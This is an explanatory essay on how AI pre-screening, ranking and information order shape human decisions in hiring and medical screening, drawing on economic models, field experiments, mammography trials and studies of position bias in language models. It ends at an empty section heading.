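# How AI pre-screening and information order shape human decisions

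## What happens when AI screens cases before a person decides

AI pre-screening is any step in which an AI system filters, ranks, summarises, scores or flags cases before a person decides on them. The cases can be job applications, hospital patients, loan requests, calls to a child-protection hotline or products in an online shop. A person, such as a manager, doctor or shopper, then makes the final choice, called the downstream decision, using whatever the AI step has passed along. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much the screening influences that decision. Regulators care too, because some legal safeguards apply only where no person has real influence over the result.

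### From the full pool to the outcome

A company might advertise one post and receive 1,000 applications. An AI system processes all of them and passes a shortlist of 100 to the hiring manager, who reviews them, interviews a few people and picks one. Of the 999 applicants who do not get the job, the AI screens out 900 before anyone at the company opens their files.

Real chains have this shape, though the proportions vary. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 2018–2022 records from pymetrics, a vendor that used online games to measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 156 employers, whose posts drew an average of 2,404 applications each. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random profiles in its database.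 The model then scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and those below 0.5 were marked "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, reasoning that nobody can read 2,404 files by hand. This assumption about what managers did would be weaker for a small pool. They cite earlier work in which recruiters with fewer applications to read still put forward people from the bottom half of the ranking 18–31% of the time.

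Some AI screens are followed by more than one human decision. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied micro1, a recruitment platform where a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. A recruiter then chooses whom to put forward, and a hiring manager interviews those people and passes or fails them. Only about a quarter of invited applicants finished the AI interview. An AI step can therefore shrink the pool without rejecting anyone, by asking for more of applicants' time.

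People also influence the decision process before the first application arrives. Each pymetrics client chose which of its employees served as the model's good examples, and someone has to set the cut-off that reduces 1,000 applications to 100.

### What the AI step can control

An AI step can control five things about what reaches the person:

- Which cases the person sees. Most managers who used pymetrics probably never looked at the applicants whom the software did not recommend.
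- In what order. At a selective US university that Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application and could read the high scorers first.
- In what words. Recruiters on micro1 receive an AI-generated report on each interview, with a link to the video and full transcript that they mostly leave unopened.
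- With what score or recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the workers who screen calls about children at risk have an algorithmic screening tool to consult as they decide which reports to take further.
- With what alert. Hospital software that looks for early signs of disease can raise an alarm about one patient and none about the patient in the next bed.

In the hiring example, all five can appear on one screen. The manager opens a ranked list of 100 names, each with two AI-written sentences and a match score. Some names also have a red flag for a gap in employment.

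In practice, the five overlap. The university's score had no cut-off, so no application advanced or was rejected on the score alone, and officers could use it to find applications that might otherwise have received little attention. But sorting cases by a score puts them in order, and that order acts as a filter if the manager runs out of time at number 40.

### How common AI screening is

Estimates for hiring differ widely, mostly because surveys count different things. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% of respondents reported AI use in recruiting. That figure includes interview scheduling and job advertisements as well as screening, so the share that lets AI filter or rank applicants must be smaller. The sample is also unweighted and probably leans towards larger employers.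 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, found that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%. Large firms use AI more and presumably attract more applications, so job seekers are likely to encounter it more often than the share of firms suggests.

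Bommasani and colleagues and Aka and colleagues both repeat a much higher figure, that over 90% of employers use algorithms or AI in hiring. It comes from older work and probably counts any software that sorts applications, including simple keyword filters. In Britain, the ISE, which represents graduate employers, separates automation from AI in *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025). It defines automation as applying a preset rule or benchmark, and AI as systems that learn from data. By these definitions, 15% of employers left game-based assessments to AI alone, and 57% fully automated their numerical reasoning tests.

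Hospitals are further along. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, reported that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. This software classifies patients or gives them a risk score, for instance for readmission or early detection of disease. That is close to pre-screening as defined above, though the figure also covers forecasts of missed appointments. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reported that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025, including generative tools, many of which draft text and don't screen patients.

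### How people respond to what they are shown

Several well-known habits of judgement come into play once the manager has the ranked list in front of her.

If the software gives a candidate 92 out of 100, a manager who would have settled on 70 unaided might write down 85. This is anchoring, the pull of the first judgement or number a person sees on their final judgement. The manager might also invite a candidate listed third but pass over the same file if it were listed sixtieth. This is position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in a list. LLMs also show this bias, which matters when an LLM draws up the list. Finally, the manager might be put off by a summary that reads "missed two of twenty deadlines" but not by one that reads "met eighteen of twenty deadlines". This is a framing effect, in which the same facts in different words lead to a different choice.

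Automation bias is broader than anchoring. It is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. A manager makes a commission error when she follows a wrong recommendation, such as inviting a candidate the software recommended without checking, when the candidate's professional licence has lapsed. She makes an omission error when she misses a forged reference because the software didn't flag it and so she didn't look. Lee and colleagues describe automation bias as over-deference by people who have the information to catch the error and still miss it. A remedy for one bias may not help with the other, because an anchored manager may read every page and still be swayed, whereas a manager with automation bias has stopped reading.

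People do not always defer to an algorithm. Lee and colleagues also review experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake then discount its forecasts, even when it still does better than the human alternative.

The usual safeguard against bad AI output is a human in the loop. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for arrangements in which people are free to review or alter what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. The manager with her 100 files fits that definition, but so would a manager who clicked "accept" 100 times in a minute, because the definition doesn't require people to use that freedom.

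Two measures help distinguish these managers. The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer changes. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, since a rate near zero can mean either that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. Lee and colleagues propose a second measure, algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when the same case appears with a more favourable AI output. Researchers can measure it without knowing which decision was correct, so it suits university admissions, where officers weigh several goals at once and there is no single right answer.

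### Who signs and whose information settles the matter

Economists studied this problem in organisations long before AI was used there. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate that board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

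Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent, who looks into the options for her. Each may or may not learn what the options are worth. If the principal learns, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent learns, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blind would probably be worse. If neither learns, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

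$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

Here $B$ is the value to her of the best option, $E$ is the chance that she becomes informed, and $e$ is the chance that the agent does. $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ she gets on average when the agent's favourite option is chosen, so it measures how well his aims match hers. The last term is the burden of her own effort to become informed.

In a hiring example with invented numbers, the manager is the principal and the AI system is the agent. She learns enough to judge for herself one time in five ($E = 0.2$), the system has a useful recommendation nine times in ten ($e = 0.9$), and its pick is worth 80% of the best one ($\alpha = 0.8$). She signs off on every hire, but 20% rest on her own judgement and 72% on the system's recommendation. She is right to follow the system, because she gets about 78% of the best possible value, not counting her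 effort, compared with 20% if she acted only on what she found out herself.

The same formula shows why good software discourages checking. A small increase in $E$ is worth $(1 - e\alpha)B$ to her per unit. Without a recommendation to fall back on, it would be worth $B$. With the numbers above, it is worth $0.28B$, so each extra hour with the files benefits her about a quarter as much as it would without the software. A manager can therefore lose real authority without being lazy or careless, and her reason to give it up grows stronger as the system improves.

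The parallel is inexact. A human agent's preferred option differs from the principal's because the agent wants to advance a career or save effort, and an AI system has neither motive. Its selection criteria can still differ from what a manager wants. The pymetrics models, for example, were trained to find people whose game results resembled those of current staff, but a manager may want a different sort of team. The manager also has less freedom than the principal in the theoretical model, who can choose any option once informed. She can choose among the 900 only if the system lets her open their files and she does so.

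Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority downwards, and AI screening tends to create two of them, overload and urgency. They note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A manager who first sees the applicants as a shortlist is in much the same position.

There is some evidence of this in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process. The employers volunteered, and the ICO examined their procedures without tracing what happened to applicants, so the finding describes how such systems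 run and can't be used to estimate how common this is across the economy.

One case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* closely matches the hiring example. A manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review every candidate, but in practice she starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority over every file, but her real authority varies with the colour, since $E$ is high for a green candidate and close to zero for a red one. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager formally makes them.

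A screening step can therefore be determinative, meaning that it settles the outcome in practice regardless of who formally signs, for one applicant but not for another who applied for the same job on the same day. Whether it is determinative can also depend on how many files there are, how the system presents them and how much the manager already knows about the work. The manager did choose one person out of 100, and nobody overruled her, but it is unclear how much of that final choice was still hers.

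## Cases the decision maker never sees

If a filter passes 100 of 1,000 applications to a hiring manager, she cannot hire any of the other 900 applicants, however carefully she reads the shortlist. Filtering differs from anchoring and position bias, which work through her judgement, because it would affect the result just as much if she had no biases.

### The arithmetic of a filter

When the AI step has the last word on who goes forward, an applicant's chance of getting the job is the product of two other chances:

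$$P(\text{chosen}) = P(\text{passed}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{passed})$$

Here "passed" means the applicant reached the shortlist. The manager influences only the right-hand factor, which can't exceed 1, so an applicant with a 70% chance of passing the screen has at most a 70% chance of getting the job, however much the manager would have liked her.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants are strong, meaning the manager would gladly hire them if she knew them well, and the screen keeps 70% of them. Her shortlist then has 35 strong applicants and 65 less suitable ones, and she cannot hire the 15 strong applicants who were screened out. If she has one post to fill, she will probably never notice the loss, because 35 strong candidates are more than she needs. If the company were recruiting 50 graduates at once, even a manager who judged every candidate perfectly could hire only 35 strong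 ones.

The screen also helps the manager. If she read 100 files chosen at random, about 5 would be from strong applicants, whereas the AI's shortlist has 35. Few managers would read 1,000 files closely for one post, so the screen should be compared with whatever rough method she would otherwise use to cut the pile, such as stopping after the first 100.

Filters can also produce unequal results that an inspection of the manager's own choices would miss. Take two equally qualified groups of 500 applicants, A and B, and a screen that passes 10% of group A and 6% of group B. The shortlist then has 50 people from A and 30 from B. The manager is perfectly even-handed and hires one in ten from each group, so she takes 5 from A and 3 from B. Her own hiring rate, $c$, cancels out:

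$$\frac{P_B(\text{chosen})}{P_A(\text{chosen})} = \frac{0.06 \times c}{0.10 \times c} = 0.6$$

Members of group B are hired at 0.6 times the rate of members of group A, whatever $c$ is. To undo this, she would have to hire shortlisted applicants from B at about 1.7 times the rate of those from A, and she would find no reason to do so in the files she sees.

Many real systems leave the rejected files a click away, and the formula then needs another term:

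$$P(\text{chosen}) = P(\text{passed})\,P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{passed}) + P(\text{held back})\,P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{held back})$$

The added term is the chance that the manager rescues a held-back file. If the manager never opens those files, that chance is zero, and the tool the company bought to help with sorting works as a hard filter, though no one decided that it should.

### Power over the options

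Aghion and Tirole's manager defers to the software because it has information she lacks. But control over the options gives power even over someone who knows exactly what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed this for local votes on public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official called the agenda setter proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. The setter wants the largest budget that can pass. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction.

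Suppose the deciding voter wants the town to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is 60, she will accept anything up to 140, so the setter proposes 140. If the fall-back is 0, the setter can get 200, twice what the voter wanted, even though she votes freely and with full information. If the fall-back is 100, nothing larger can pass and the setter has no power.

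So the setter's power grows as the alternative gets worse. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters with a crumbling bridge will approve a more expensive replacement than voters with a sound one, although the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also warn that budget reviews which start every programme from zero, an idea then before the US Congress, might strengthen the agencies under review, since nobody wants a useful programme to get nothing.

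In hiring, the shortlist is the proposal. If the manager rejects everyone on it, her fall-back is to leave the post empty, advertise again or read through the discarded files. A manager who needs someone by Monday will accept a weaker shortlist than one who can wait until spring. If the company makes the other 900 files easy to search, her fall-back improves and the screen has less influence on her choice.

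The parallel is loose in places. The manager picks among 100 people, so she has far more choice than a voter who can only say yes or no. The role of setter also belongs less to the software than to whoever chose its cut-off and training examples, perhaps without realizing it. Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what they are missing, but the manager can't tell from her shortlist that 15 strong applicants are absent. Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. In both cases, though, whoever fixes the options can change the result without taking any part in the choice.

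### AI interviews and who reaches the final round

Aka and colleagues ran two field experiments to test whether AI can improve a filter. On micro1, recruiters screen candidates for the hiring manager, and the experiments changed the information recruiters had.

One experiment covered four jobs: frontend engineer, quality assurance engineer, machine learning engineer and data engineer. Of 4,323 applicants, 1,108 completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly split these 1,108 into two groups. Recruiters saw each résumé with a score based on keywords, and for one group they also saw the AI interview report, which rates the candidate on each skill the job requires. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists from both groups, without seeing any AI reports or knowing that an experiment was under way.

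Of the finalists chosen with the AI report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. These figures count people who didn't turn up as failures. The gap is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

Recruiters with the report chose finalists whose résumé scores were about 5.5 points lower on average, but roughly 48% of these finalists had AI ratings of at least mid-level on every skill tested, compared with 23% of the other finalists. The hiring manager passed skilled candidates from both groups at about the same rate, near 54%. The manager's standard seems to have stayed the same while the people who reached the interview changed, as expected if the report acted as a filter.

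The report probably helped because résumés are poor evidence of skill. In the other experiment, about 21% of people who finished the AI interview had listed a required skill on which the AI gave them its lowest rating, which is for people who show no proficiency. Aka and colleagues hired a senior developer to assess 60 of the transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings. The developer agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown a skill, and the AI was more generous in every disagreement.

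That other experiment put the AI interview into a live search for a junior frontend engineer. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants to a route that began with an invitation to the AI interview, and the other 8,957 to the usual route, where recruiters worked from résumés. Recruiters on each route chose 35 finalists. On the AI route 19 finalists passed the final interview, compared with 12 on the usual route, a difference of seven people, or 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is 11.8 points, and when Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random, a gap at least this large appeared about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points and makes chance a less likely explanation. Part of the gap may also come from the recruiters on the AI route having nearly three times as many applicants to choose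 from. The researchers' simulations put that part at 4.5 points under one set of assumptions.

Three-quarters of invited applicants, 19,133 people, did not complete the AI interview but stayed in the pool. Recruiters could pick them but in practice ignored them and concentrated on the 287 people who had finished the interview and met the platform's pass mark. So the rescue term in the formula was close to zero.

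It is hard to tell whether the company lost good people this way. The résumé scores of those who dropped out were only about 1.4 points lower than those of people who finished, and age, education, experience and gender together explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Aka and colleagues looked up some of the applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Among those who had skipped the interview, 16% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had taken it and failed. They interpret this as a sign that people who finish are searching harder for work. That is plausible, but a skilled engineer who is happy in her job would also skip a 40-minute interview with a machine and report no new job. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, which found that requiring a recorded interview assessed by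 AI cut the share who continued by about 53%. The effect was strongest among the best-qualified applicants and among women.

The interview also moved work from the firm to the applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it cut recruiters' time from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours taking it. That is about 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved.

Both experiments involved junior technical jobs, where the AI report is likely to add the most. In older platform data on 183 roles, the researchers measured how well a model could tell people who passed the final interview from people who failed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI ratings raised the score from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. The researchers have no data on how anyone performed once hired, so the experiments show that an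 AI interview helps predict the result of a human interview, not whether it helps predict good work. Two of the four authors list micro1 as an affiliation. The blind final interview guards against some of the bias this might cause, but not against a favourable choice of jobs to study.

### When fewer options lead to better choices

Filtering can also help people who could otherwise have considered every option. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) asked 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, while the fire may spread from the others. An AI agent trained on the game rates how good it would be to put out each burning tile. The system greys out the tiles with poor ratings, and the player must choose from the rest.

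A single number, $\varepsilon$, sets how many options remain. The system rescales the AI's ratings at each step so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It keeps a tile $a$ if

$$\tilde{q}(a) + W \ge \tilde{q}(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$$

where $\tilde{q}(a)$ is the tile's rescaled rating and $W$ is a very small random bonus. Suppose five tiles are burning, with ratings of 1, 0.96, 0.91, 0.6 and 0. Leaving the bonus aside, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps every tile that scores at least 0.9, so the player chooses among three. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ she chooses between two. At $\varepsilon = 1$ she has all five and plays as if there were no filter, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ only the AI's favourite remains and she is just pressing the button.

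Because $\varepsilon$ is a score margin, the number of tiles the player can choose from changes from step to step. When the AI rates several tiles nearly alike, she can choose among them, but when it rates one far above the others, she may have no choice. By contrast, a hiring screen that always passes 100 people rejects the candidate ranked 101st even if the 100th scored almost the same.

The random bonus helps find the best setting. It makes the average result change gradually with $\varepsilon$, so a test at one value helps predict the results at nearby values. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average result can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in $\varepsilon$. Their search procedure relies on this limit. It tests the middle of each half of the range from 0 to 1, drops the stretches that do clearly worse, and divides the remaining ones again.

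The best settings were narrow, at about 0.08 to 0.12. With the best one, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone, measured by how much of the forest caught fire. Most of the 29.65% gain comes from the AI, which easily beat unaided players. The 2.31% gain is more interesting because it means that people added something to a system that was much better than they were. The AI also had the state of the game, so this gain probably came from players choosing better than the AI among actions it ranked nearly equal.

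The result is an exception to the worry about filters, but it comes from one toy game. No player received the AI's ratings as optional advice, so the experiment can't show that forbidding a choice works better than advising against it. The game also has a clear score, which the researchers used to tune $\varepsilon$ over thousands of plays. To tune a hiring screen this way, an employer would need to know how the hires turned out at each setting, including settings loose enough to let in people the screen now rejects.

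### Deciding how much reading a scan gets

Breast screening has much larger trials, and most of them use AI to decide how much human attention each scan gets instead of removing cases outright. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and for scans scoring 8 or more they could switch on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them.

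Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. It needed 44.2% fewer readings and produced about as many false alarms (772 against 765). The radiologists also kept control over the cases they read. They were told to call back every woman with a risk score in roughly the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of this group.

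Cancers found at screening can't show what the lighter reading missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore waited at least two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, but the results rule out an increase of more than 20%, which the researchers had defined in advance as unacceptable. The AI procedure caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%, and both correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

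Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed about 80,000 women in the trial in an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. They found that 36 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group were among the scans with a single reader. Only six were among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, or about one cancer in every 5,000 scans. Among scans that scored 10, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 scans. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, 76% of the AI group's scans would have gone unread and 2.5% of the detected cancers would have been missed.

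That 2.5% may make the software look better than it is, because the radiologist who read a low-scoring scan knew its score. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would reduce false alarms on low-risk scans, but it could also lead a radiologist to miss a real cancer. *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings*, an AuntMinnie news report on a German study called PRAIM, notes that radiologists spent less time on scans the AI had tagged as normal, which is some evidence that the label affects their attention. This did not visibly harm the German programme's results. In PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 and ordinary reading found 5.7, with similar rates of calling women back, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

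Interval cancers, which the radiologists did not catch, are a harder test of the low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version that MASAI used with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rules more than half of the cancers that people had missed would have gone to a single reader with either version. Many of these tumours were probably impossible to see at the time, though Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. An improvement measured on cancers that people catch may not extend to the ones they miss.

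In a Spanish trial that went further, radiologists following the AI strategy did not read the scans that the AI rated as low risk, which were about two-thirds of the total (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but the strategy also called back 14.8% more women and failed the trial's test that callbacks should not rise by more than a set margin. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional kind of X-ray, detections and callbacks stayed about the same.

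MASAI's 29% gain in detection is unusual. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found almost the same pooled detection rate with AI as with double reading (a ratio of 1.01). Designs that use AI for triage cut radiologists' first readings by 44–70% and callbacks by about 11% on average. Triage therefore usually reduces work while finding about the same number of cancers. MASAI combined triage with on-screen marks and visible risk scores, and its design doesn't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers detected.

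### What becomes of the discarded cases

A high share of correct rejections is weak evidence that a filter works well. In the invented hiring example, the screen rejected 900 people and was right about 885 of them, or 98.3%. Rejecting 900 people at random would have been right 95% of the time, because strong candidates are rare. It is more useful to measure the share of the cases it is meant to find that a filter loses. The hiring screen lost 30% of the strong candidates. A filter that rejected MASAI's lowest scores would have lost 2.5% of the cancers that radiologists found, a figure that leaves out any cancers they missed.

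Someone has to review the discarded cases to learn that share, unless the mistakes are discovered another way. In breast screening they often are, because a woman with a missed cancer is usually diagnosed later, and researchers can use Sweden's cancer registers to trace the diagnosis back to her scan. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says that the MASAI team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. The team will also run the software on scans from the double-reading group, whose radiologists saw no risk scores.

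Employers have no such register. If a rejected applicant does well at a competitor, the first company has no record of it and will go on thinking that its screen works. It could read a sample of the rejected files, but 90 of the 900 would contain only one or two of the 15 strong applicants, so a small sample could easily miss the problem.

Checking the rejected cases also recovers some good ones. The 36 cancers among MASAI's lower-scoring scans counted as detected because a radiologist still read every scan. A screen that rejects 30% of the good cases may do little harm if people then read the rejected cases carefully. If it rejects only 2.5%, leaving them unchecked may be acceptable when finding each one takes 5,000 readings. Screening is dangerous when it rejects many good cases and nobody checks them, which can easily happen when an employer has 1,000 applications and one busy manager.

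## How the order and wording of its input change what a language model passes on

An LLM that compares applicants reads the job advert and their files as one continuous text, so the files have to be in some order. The model's pick can depend on that order, on an applicant's name, or on which chatbot polished the cover letter. A manager who receives a shortlist of 100 from 1,000 applicants can't see any of these influences. She might have received a somewhat different shortlist if the software had loaded the files in reverse.

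### Swapping the order

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, distinguish two biases that can affect which candidates a model recommends. One is position bias, where the model favours a place in the list, and the other is a preference for certain labels, such as "A" or "C", picked up from its training text. Recruiters can't easily avoid labels, because it is impractical for a model to identify its choice by repeating a whole résumé. Models also tend to neglect documents in the middle of a long input.

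The usual test for order effects is to present the same candidates in a different order. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between Asha and Ben, then swaps the order of their résumés and asks again. If the model picks whoever comes second both times, the company has learned nothing about which of them is better. The order did not determine the choice if the model picks Ben both times.

One pair could be a fluke, so testers run many. Say the company tries 100 pairs in both orders and gets 200 picks. In 70 pairs the model chooses the same person both times. In 24 it chooses whoever is second, and in 6 whoever is first. The pick changes in 30 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. The first-listed candidate wins 70 + 12 = 82 of the 200 picks, or 41%, and the distance from an even split is the position bias:

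$$\left|\frac{82}{200} - 0.5\right| = 0.09$$

Position bias and flip rate measure different things. If 15 of the 30 unstable pairs had favored the first position and 15 the second, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 30%. Four candidates can be listed in 24 different orders, and testers can run them all.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal whether a model favors an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of chatbot answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more than 95% consistent across repeat runs but still had a position bias above 0.10.

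Counting only which option a model picks can also miss part of the effect. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. In one task, reversing the answer options reduced how often it chose the programme that prevented more harm from 99.6% to 65.6%. In another, it chose the right answer every time, but its probability for that answer fell from 93.6% to 86.5% when the answer moved from first to second. Software that advances a case only when the probability is above 90% would have treated the two orders differently.

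### How large the effect is now

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how the order of résumés affects which one a model picks. They built 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing specific qualifications so that they knew which of two was stronger. The four models they tested, all open-weight, picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, which may explain some of the shortfall. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top.

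Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rank sets of four job applicants, borrowers or emergency patients, with ties allowed. First-listed cases gained 0.11 places on average, or roughly one place in every nine rankings. That is about twice the largest effect of race they measured on the same rankings, though the difference between the two could be chance. Both the models and the prompts differ from those of Roy and colleagues, so it is hard to say why the direction reversed. An employer can't correct for position bias by assuming it always favours the same end of the list.

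Some models now show almost no position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests on chatbot answers, it was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small, cheap models generally did worst, but the newer GPT-5.4 (0.083) did worse than GPT-4o (0.045). Bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on the chatbot answers, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared written summaries, 908 of its verdicts depended on the order, and 794 of those favored the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts. A low bias score on chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that a model will show little bias on résumés.

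Most of the instability occurs in close calls, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested models on pairs of texts that teachers had ranked by readability. Résumé screening involves many close calls. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled to treat equally qualified applicants as equal, although larger models generally judged better. In a pool of 1,000, order probably matters a good deal for applicants ranked around 100th but little for outstanding ones.

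### Shuffling, averaging and scoring one at a time

The simplest remedy is to run the comparison several times in random orders and combine the results. This spreads the advantage of a good position evenly, but it has two drawbacks.

Running the same applicants through a model in several orders takes more computing. Suppose the job advert and each résumé are 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process and vendors charge for). Ranking 100 applicants in a single prompt takes 101,000 tokens of input, and ranking them in ten shuffled orders takes about a million. Comparing every pair in both orders would take nearly 30 million.

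The other cost is a loss of discrimination. A common way to model a comparison is

$$P(\text{better candidate wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + b)}}$$

where $q$ is the candidate's advantage in quality as the model perceives it and $b$ is the push from position. With $q = 1$ and no position bias, the better candidate wins 73% of the time. Now let the model favour second place strongly, so that $b$ is 2 when the better candidate is second and −2 when she is first. She wins 95% of the time in second place and 27% in first, and the average is 61%. Averaging has kept her ahead, but by much less, so a little noise can more easily push her down the ranking. *OSCAR* (2026) found this in real data. After swapping and averaging, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to quality was only 54% of the figure that *OSCAR* obtained by estimating the position effect separately and adjusting for it.

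Scoring one applicant at a time prevents candidate order from affecting the result, because the prompt contains no other candidates. In the study by Roy and colleagues, scores from 0 to 100 also reflected added or missing qualifications better than yes-or-no verdicts did. In the example above, scoring would use 200,000 tokens, because the model has to reread the advert for each résumé. That is twice as many as a single ranking but a fifth as many as ten shuffles. Du and Liu object that a model scoring applicants separately can't compare them. They instead retrain the model with a different way of encoding each résumé's position in the text, which most employers could not do themselves.

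Single scores also need calibrating. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An applicant who scored 60 would usually pass with MiniMax-M3 and fail with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even within one model, the score can fall without changing the verdict. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé 72.0 on average, and 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it shortlisted both versions every time.

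### More search results, worse picks

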